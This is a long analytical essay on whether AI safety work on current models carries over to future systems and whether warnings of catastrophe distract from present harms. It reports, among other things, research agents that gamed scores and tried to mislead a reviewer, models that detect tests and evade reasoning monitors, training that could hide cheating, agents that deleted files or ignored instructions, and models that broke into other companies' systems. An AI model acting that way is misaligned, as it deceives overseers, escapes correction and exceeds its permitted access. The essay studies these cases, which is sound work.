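Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find remedies by themselves. They chose ten failures in small models that anyone can download. Some are typical concerns of AI ethics, such as social bias and violations of privacy. Others, such as deception and power seeking, are closer to what people fear from advanced AI. For each failure, the search worked like this:

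1. Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, read a survey of earlier research and proposed training methods.
2. Another copy of the model checked their code for shortcuts, such as using the test questions.
3. An approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests. It rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
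5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on each test by the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour that it closed. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another scores 30%, not 50%.

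For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety, who covered seven of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents with a human idea did not affect their performance.

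These methods could already help developers who release small models. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

There is also some evidence that the improvements carry over to more capable models. They persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, although these were still far smaller than the leading commercial models. In a more relevant test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on a common capability index, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a large gap. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further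 training on other tasks.

The search procedure may carry over better than any single remedy. A company could repeat the search on each new model if it had good tests for the failures it wanted to fix. Test quality matters because agents that worked on only one test failed to find methods that also helped elsewhere. If a failure first appears in a more capable model, there will be no test for it yet.

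Chen and colleagues found that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer.

### Looking inside the models

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models. Until recently, many hoped to explain a model completely, which would help with current models and might also reveal whether a future one was hiding something.

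A method that looks promising in a simple model can fail in a more capable one. Alexander's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how, in 2023, researchers matched combinations of artificial neurons to concepts in a very simple 512-neuron model. By 2025 they had found that such strategies didn't work on real language models. A combination that seemed to stand for "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text unrelated to religion.

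Pessimistic lessons from one system can also fail to apply to later ones. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that unusual design flaws in an early image model led researchers to conclude wrongly that networks are tangled. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer made sense to them. After ordinary design improvements, he says, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but if he is right, the field spent years solving a problem that later models mostly didn't have.

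In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, recommends proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models and which stand in for more serious problems later.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the company needs to find out why its models have misbehaved. Another is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning without writing it down than earlier Claude models.

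The new priorities are clearly useful now, because a tool that reads a model's internal activity could catch misbehaviour that the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. They also prepare for more capable systems, but over a much shorter period. A tool ready in 18 months will have to work on models more capable than today's, though perhaps not on the kind of superintelligence Dung describes. Lindsey's update doesn't show that the tools would still work on such a system.

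### Judgement, skills and habits

Even if AI agents can find remedies, someone has to decide which problems are worth solving. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could help with that. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them out of five. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, all cases where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

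Claude Fable 5, the best model at choosing the better of two proposals, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Most models were close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each result could be off by about ten percentage points, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

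A reader commenting on the *TASTE* announcement objected that people and models both had too little time, and estimated that the people had about ten minutes per proposal. That may explain some of the poor results. But *IdeaTaste* (2026), a larger study of research in general, found a similar weakness when it compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. The proposals covered many of the same topics as the papers but rarely took the same concrete approaches, and expert reviewers rated the proposals less likely to succeed.

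For now, people have to choose the direction of safety research, and they find it hard too. Before discussion, the researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Confident claims that a particular project will help with future systems therefore deserve some doubt.

Talking through disagreements raised agreement to 68% for the judgements that researchers felt confident about afterwards. Such habits are useful for studying any kind of AI, as are some of the rules that Chen and colleagues set for their agents, which had to describe each method before seeing its results and had no access to the final test.

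Skilled people can also move between problems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that build and run its models. This suggests that general engineering skill carries over, but also that people don't need years of experience with present harms to start on safety work. It is too early to know how much these employees have achieved.

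### Why a remedy may stop working

A more capable system may recognise when people are testing it. According to OpenAI's own safety report, which *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. Those signs don't prove that the low rate is misleading. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so the model can't have memorised them, but it could still recognise an unfamiliar question as a test.

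A fix may also hide a problem without removing it. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of runs and its monitors catch every case. After further training, they catch cheating in only 2% of runs. The monitors' results would be the same whether the model now cheats in 2% of runs or still cheats in 10% and has learned to hide four cases out of five. This worry has some empirical support, since OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

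Handing safety research to AI agents could make such mistakes harder to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how this could happen even if the agents never tried to sabotage anything. Much safety research involves questions that people can't easily check, and the agents might repeat the same kind of error in work that looked convincing to people and to other agents. A company could then release a misaligned system, confident that it was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this danger by choosing failures that existing tests could measure, so their success may not extend to harder questions.

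Some present injustices have no technical counterpart in future systems. Better record-matching would have prevented the mix-up over Bismillah Bee's husband, but officials rejected her again after admitting that mistake. She needed someone with the power to overrule them and a reason to listen to her. Work on record-matching need not teach engineers how to provide that.

### What should count as AI safety

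Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is large or small, present or future. They argue against counting present work only when it prepares for a future catastrophe. Under that narrower definition, every project on today's systems would have to show that its results carry over to more capable ones.

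They argue that the narrower definition separates problems with the same cause. A language model can produce hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because it learned from text containing both. The study by Chen and colleagues supports this point, since the same search procedure reduced both social bias and power seeking.

Under the narrower definition, the value of work on current models also depends on whether future systems will be similar enough for the lessons to apply. Two teams could run almost the same experiment, and only the team that presented it as preparation for advanced AI would count as doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the definition shuts out people with useful knowledge. They also worry that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules for the products they already sell.

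An obvious reply is that a field needs priorities, and that if AI safety covers every harm from AI, work on the worst dangers may get less money and attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this work would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced harm more than other work did, though they suspect it wouldn't.

This answer assumes that a community can rank projects by how much harm they will prevent, but the researchers in the TASTE study often disagreed even about proposals on the same question. A smaller group with a fixed purpose can develop expertise without constantly debating its priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for instance, says it chooses problems partly by what it can do better than others.

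That is a good reason to have specialists in catastrophic risk, but not to treat their specialty as the whole field, just as having cancer researchers doesn't put heart disease outside medicine. The broader definition also doesn't settle which risks should come first. A longtermist who counts 100 trillion future people would still put catastrophe first, while someone who counts only people alive today might not.

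Even the broader definition doesn't cover everything that matters about AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that questions of power, legitimacy and justice are often not about reducing harm. Explaining to Bee why the state refused her card might not improve the system or prevent future errors, but she may still be entitled to an explanation.

### If nothing carried over

Much of the work on current AI failures would be worth doing even if companies replaced every AI system in 2028 with a completely different kind, and nothing learned from the old systems was of any use.

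*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. Nobody has verified the reports, and the sample can't be used to estimate how common such incidents are. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them as negligible or minor, but 618 as hard to fix and 121 as causing irreversible or critical harm. Making agents less likely to delete files or ignore instructions would prevent some of this harm between now and 2028. If developers used the methods that Chen and colleagues found, people would also encounter less bias and fewer invented facts during that time.

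Other projects would lose nearly all their value if they didn't help prepare for more capable systems. The main purpose of the TASTE study was to find out whether AI can help direct safety research as systems become more capable. Claude Sonnet 5's work on an early version of Opus 4.8 didn't directly benefit users, because Anthropic had already released a version with a better score.

Work on today's systems is worthwhile if its immediate and later benefits together at least cover its cost. A £1 million project that prevents £3 million of damage by 2028 is worthwhile even if it does nothing to prepare for more capable systems. If it prevents only £400,000 of damage, it has to produce at least £600,000 of benefit later.

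A longtermist may think the later benefit matters far more in both cases, if the work makes extinction even slightly less likely. But the work could make extinction more likely if a company releases a dangerous system because a remedy hid a problem without fixing it. So the work's value as preparation could be very large or negative, while its value to people using AI now is smaller but much easier to check.

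## Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms or serve other interests

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's worry about companies that talk of distant catastrophes combines two charges. The first, which researchers call the distraction hypothesis, is that warnings of catastrophe take attention away from present harms. The second is that the warnings serve other interests, such as a company's share price or an ideology.

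Either charge can be true without the other. A researcher with nothing to gain could frighten people into forgetting about faulty benefits systems, and a company could use talk of extinction to impress investors without reducing public concern about bias.

### The charges from 2023 to 2026

Both charges spread in 2023. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Weeks later, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. They compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and wrote that fear of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price (2024) quotes these passages in *Big bang, low bar*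 to dispute them.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue that warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms and serve other interests. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. They argue that companies publish poor research that directs regulators towards imaginary dangers. Their example is the voluntary promises that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless. But they don't show that officials would otherwise have passed binding rules on, say, housing discrimination. In 2026, Bender told the BBC that companies draw attention to dangers for humanity and away from environmental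 damage and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*.

The charge of ideology comes mainly from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher. They trace the effort to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that racist and classist attitudes remain widespread among the people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for harming marginalised groups. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their paper. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

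Some critics writing in 2026 concede more to those who warn of catastrophe. In an interview for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said that of course we should worry about the apocalypse, but that it is "stealing all the attention". He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them, and he fears that nobody will discuss such policies if the public conversation turns to whether AI will kill us all.

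Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that a decade of "doomer" talk has mostly helped the leading companies become richer and more powerful, because investors give them billions more after each warning. Yet he accepts that many people at those companies believe what they say. The science writer Philip Ball takes a similar view of their sincerity. He argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has spent years presenting its founders as geniuses whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that the founders now seem to believe this themselves. He thinks journalists therefore ask how likely extinction is when they should ask why these people count as the experts.

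### Replies from risk management

The philosopher Huw Price replies that in safety engineering, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the evening before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. A NASA official said he was appalled by their advice, and their managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the real rate at about 1 in 100.

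For AI, Price suggests a stricter standard based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He calls this rate a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could kill everyone. People who dismiss the danger would need to be extremely confident, and he doubts that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to justify such confidence. One objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

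Price's principle helps decide when a danger deserves investigation, but not how much of a regulator's time it should take. Mollick could accept it and still complain that jobs get too little attention. Price also says that decision-makers should ignore attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of their advice. Hanna and Bender would say that their own attacks do bear on credibility, because they accuse the companies of publishing research that outsiders can't reproduce.

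Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, address the problem of limited time more directly. They point out that large organisations already deal with many kinds of risk. A chemicals company may face spills this year and the possibility that its whole business will become unviable. A competent board would not stop an executive from raising one of these problems just because the other exists. Sætra and Danaher suggest placing AI risks on a grid by likelihood and impact. They tentatively put extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at very high likelihood and lower impact. A society can then decide whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it on or stop the activity that causes it.

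Both sides can use the grid to disagree about something specific, such as where extinction belongs, but some critics would refuse to use it. Sætra and Danaher distinguish between assessing a risk and the politics of talking about it. Someone who thinks that merely discussing extinction gives power to the wrong people won't be satisfied with a low likelihood score. Sætra and Danaher also acknowledge that if attention is scarce, suppressing some discussions might be morally right. Whether attention is scarce in this way is an empirical question.

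### Three experiments with frightening headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants; Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

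Each experiment worked in the same way:

1. The researchers took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they differed in content but not in tone.
2. They assigned people to groups. One group read five items about catastrophe, another read five about present harms, and another read five about benefits. A control group read nothing.
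3. Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI is of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings. The figures in brackets are P values, which give the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted them because they tested 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck if no headline had any effect.

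| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
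| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. If they also distracted people from present harms, the ratings in the last four rows should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates in those rows are positive, and only the rise in Study 1 is clearly different from zero.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual significance threshold after adjustment. People who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter somewhat less if they happened. The distraction hypothesis predicts this, so the researchers were right to test for it again. In Study 3 the estimate was slightly positive. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely among the people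 in that study. Study 3 was also larger, and each person rated every statement, rather than one of each kind as in Study 2. However, all its participants were American, so it can't rule out an effect specific to Britain.

People in every group of Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. But they rated the two about equal in impact. Taken literally, these ratings imply that biased software would be about as bad as the end of humanity. Participants may have been thinking of how much an outcome would affect society in general, or may not have imagined the catastrophe in any detail.

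### What a rating can't measure

A person can rate both catastrophe and bias at ten, so raising one score doesn't require lowering the other. Attention is more limited, because a newspaper has one front page and a minister who spends an hour on superintelligence has an hour less for benefits software. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure news space, money or lawmakers' time. They also recorded opinions after a single reading of five items, while critics such as Mollick are concerned about months of coverage.

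People can be concerned about an issue without giving it much attention. Many tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but in Gallup's polls only about half a percent name AI or advancing computer technology as the most important issue. Someone could report the same concern about job loss before and after a wave of warnings of catastrophe, yet stop reading about job loss.

Some figures from 2023 cover these other kinds of attention. The warnings that spring were an unusually sudden wave, so we can compare what happened before and after them:

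- **Laws and policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded an advocacy group called the Algorithmic Justice League, described it as "quite comprehensive". But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.
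- **Public interest.** Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were more common after the wave than in the months before it. Allowing for interest in AI as a whole, more searches about extinction went with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer about copyright. For most topics there was no clear relationship.
- **Money.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year. Its grant in 2021 had been worth about $110,000 a year. Its support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

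These figures are evidence against the claim that the warnings reduced support for other causes. They can't show what would have happened without the warnings, because ChatGPT had just made the public and donors more interested in every aspect of AI. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 articles on AI one year, 60 of them about present harms, and 300 the next year, 120 of them about present harms. Coverage of present harms doubled, but its share fell from 60% to 40%. Critics would call that distraction if the other 180 articles replaced further articles about bias, but the warnings took nothing away if the editor would otherwise have filled the space with sport.

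Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who with Sayash Kapoor regards AI as a normal technology, used to argue that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms, but in 2025 he said he had been wrong. He distinguished between the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, and the work of groups that campaign for policies. He thought the warnings had not distracted from present harms in either case, since campaigners on each side had often benefited from the other's work, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

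### Two research communities that rarely meet

Studies of the research literature find that AI ethics and AI safety are largely separate research communities. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from more than 100,000 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had co-written papers and found that 83.1% of the ties between co-authors were within one community, compared with about half if safety and ethics researchers had chosen one another at random.

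Only 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the few links between the communities.

The 83.1% figure is hard to interpret because many researchers belong to both communities. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of authors with at least two papers in the collection as mixed because they had used keywords from both lists. The study also reports 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The three percentages are exactly consistent if every tie joins two people from these two groups, with no third group for mixed authors. So the calculation seems to either leave mixed authors out or assign each of them to one side. If it leaves them out, the figure describes the division between specialists and excludes the people most likely to bridge it. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared authors, a smaller share of links, 71.2%, fell within one community.

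In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and laboratories. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it discussed the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Based on these scores, they put 95.4% of the papers in a category called disengagement. Of the other 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to attack the other side, and less likely to acknowledge the other field or try to connect the two.

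Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage with the dispute, but a paper gets the lowest score for engagement just by not mentioning the other field. Someone who invents a better test for racial bias in mortgage decisions has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. Most of the 95.4% may be ordinary specialised research by researchers who had no opinion about the dispute.

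The separation between the two fields also doesn't show that safety research distracts from ethics research. To do that, safety research would have to take something that ethics research would otherwise have had, such as money, staff or room at a conference. Two fields that ignore each other can both grow, especially if they have different funders, and two that work closely together can still share a budget unequally, with one taking most of it. The papers in the study by Roytburg and Miller divide almost equally, with 2,959 on ethics, 2,874 on safety and 609 mixed, so ethics research had not become marginal at these conferences. To find distraction, researchers would need to follow individual grants and careers and see whether money or people moved from ethics to safety after the warnings became prominent.

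Roytburg and Miller mention the distraction argument but don't try to judge it. They suggest that such disagreements help explain why the communities are separate. If so, the separation would be partly a result of the quarrel, not evidence for either side.

### The resignation that 100 million people saw

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. Explaining his resignation in posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He called for closer coordination between companies and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

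The posts had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with posts about earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

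Narayanan and Kapoor say that Coxon's resignation received orders of magnitude more coverage than attacks that AI systems had carried out on real companies two months earlier. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that versions of Claude had done the same to three other organisations, after a configuration error gave them access to the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor think the difference in coverage shows that the media favour warnings of extinction over dangers with better evidence. They consider the warnings sincere but mistaken, and think they make AI safety harder to achieve.

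This striking contrast doesn't quite show that Coxon's warning distracted people from the attacks. The attacks came first, so his posts can't have pushed them out of the news in July. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give other reasons for the lack of interest: few people think much about AI, hacking is in the news every day, and no ordinary person was known to have suffered. After Coxon resigned, Nairametrics and others described the attacks as background to his warning, so some readers probably first heard of them because of him. The episode does show that journalists and the public respond much more strongly to a prediction of extinction than to a documented failure. That could distract people in future if companies or campaigners learn that only warnings of extinction get a response.

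Governments also neglect well-documented dangers when nobody is talking about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of pandemics. In 2019, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that preparing would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Governments did not prepare adequately before COVID-19, and since then have funded only a fraction of what is needed. Similarly, if Telangana's officials ignore errors in Samagra Vedika, they probably do so for local reasons unrelated to talk of superintelligence.

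Present harms may even have helped Coxon's warning to spread. Lichtenberg points out that by September 2026 many Americans were already angry about the data centres that run AI. In one survey, 64% opposed building them rapidly and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. There was no such anger when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. If this explanation is right, concern about electricity bills made people more willing to listen to a warning about extinction, so one concern helped the other instead of competing with it for attention.

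Another explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it and it spreads further. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the 100 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right or more credible than Leike or Sharma.

### Who gains from a warning

Coxon wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He therefore gave up money and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This makes it implausible that he acted from self-interest, but it doesn't make his forecast any more accurate. An executive who owns shares has an obvious interest in making AI sound powerful but may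 still be right about the danger.

Motives matter most when we have to take someone's word for something. If a company says its unreleased model is too dangerous for the public, outsiders can't check, and the company's interests are a good reason to ask for proof. Motives matter much less when the evidence is public, as with a break-in that the victim can confirm.

Some warnings about AI may also have served as advertising. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it was supposedly too dangerous, then released it without any disaster. In April 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic gave only a few selected companies access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues more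 generally that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Unlike GPT-2, however, Mythos was evidently dangerous in the wrong hands, because it had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. This is true whether or not the announcement also helped Anthropic's sales.

Warnings that attract investors may put off everyone else. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* cites a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57% of respondents said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and suggests that the companies' messages are partly to blame. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, mocked Anthropic's announcement about Mythos as "fear-based marketing", but soon afterwards OpenAI restricted access to a security tool of its own.

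Marcus goes further, saying that each warning brings in billions more from investors. Investment has grown while the warnings have continued, but AI systems have also improved enormously, which would attract investors anyway. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare how investors respond to frightening statements with how they respond to impressive new models.

### Inviting rules and avoiding them

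Critics also suspect the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. If a government required a £10 million safety test for every advanced model, one test would cost a company with sales of £10 billion 0.1% of those sales, but it would cost a new competitor with sales of £20 million half of its sales. A large firm might therefore welcome the rule, and talk of extinction could help to get it passed.

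The critics disagree about what the companies want. The *Nature* editorial says the warnings weaken the case for regulation. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Sætra and Danaher quote, thinks the signatories of the 2023 statements wanted new regulators who would protect their position, and wanted to slow or distort the European Union's AI law. These aims are compatible if a company wants weak rules on present harms and expensive rules on advanced models. But unless a critic says which rule a company supports and who would gain from it, anything the company does seems to confirm the charge.

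A 2026 column from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes Anthropic's statement that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and treats the statement as a way to manufacture public trust. If Anthropic had opposed a pause, critics would reasonably have called that self-interested too. A better test is what a company does when a binding rule would cost it money. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, accuses the large companies of fighting serious regulation and then asking for help when the dangers they helped to create arrive. That accusation is easier to check because there are records of lobbying.

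### Whether the origin of an idea discredits it

Gebru and Torres's charge concerns where the wish to build AGI came from. Even if they are right about that history, designers' beliefs about eugenics do not determine whether an AI system can break into a hospital's computers. Not everyone who fears a catastrophe belongs to the movements they criticise. Strong longtermism, which puts the far future first, is one reason to worry about extinction, but anyone who expects to be alive in ten years also has reason to worry for their own sake.

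Their history could still matter, because if the people who decide which dangers to study come from a narrow group, they may overlook harms that fall on others and have an odd idea of a good future. A superintelligent system that faithfully carried out the wishes of a few rich men could be safe in a technical sense and terrible for everyone else. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers stop trying to build an all-purpose system and work instead on AI for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures. Their criticism applies most directly to people who want to build AGI, and less to someone like Coxon, who left the industry and wants it to stop.

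### The executives' words in court

Opponents can also use a company's warnings against it. In November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or releasing new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The complaint relies partly on statements by the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a one-in-four chance that things will go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has said that AI could destroy civilisation.

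The groups rely on a California law against unfair business practices. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems, citing break-ins by AI agents and the possibility of a permanent loss of control. No court has yet ruled on these claims. The case shows that a warning can seriously harm the company, which anyone who offers a purely commercial explanation would have to account for. It doesn't prove that the executives were sincere, since they may have misjudged how others would use their words.

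The groups also say that they had to divert money and staff from other planned work to deal with the harms AI threatens. They blame the companies' products for this, not the people who warn about extinction. Public Citizen and its fellow plaintiffs include campaigners for consumers and for children's online safety, and they evidently don't think that talking about catastrophe weakens their case about present harms.

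Other lawsuits begin with injuries that have already happened. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of harming children by giving them guidance on self-harm and making them addicted to ChatGPT. In September the state also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. In October, eight more states sued, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others. They want financial penalties and court orders forbidding OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

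## Where the two concerns support the same measures and where they compete

People who worry about present harms and people who worry about catastrophe can both support the eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI. When one measure serves both concerns, it makes little practical difference whether one concern matters only for the sake of the other, but it does when the best measure for each is different and someone has to choose.

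### Cooperating without agreeing

Baum proposed in 2018 that presentists and futurists stop arguing about which AI matters more and look for actions that help with both. He thought the more important division was between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists can both be societalists, and he suggested three things they could do together:

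- **Change the norms of the field.** If researchers get used to caring about the social effects of today's systems, they may still care when what is now long-term AI becomes near-term.
- **Do technical research that applies to any AI.** In an earlier article, Baum (2016) gave the examples of a military drone that kills civilians as well as terrorists, and a superintelligence that is supposed to work on the stock market but physically attacks people. In both cases, engineers need a way to stop a machine from causing harmful side effects while it pursues its goal.
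- **Build expertise in government.** Officials who learn how AI works in order to regulate self-driving cars will be better prepared for more capable systems.

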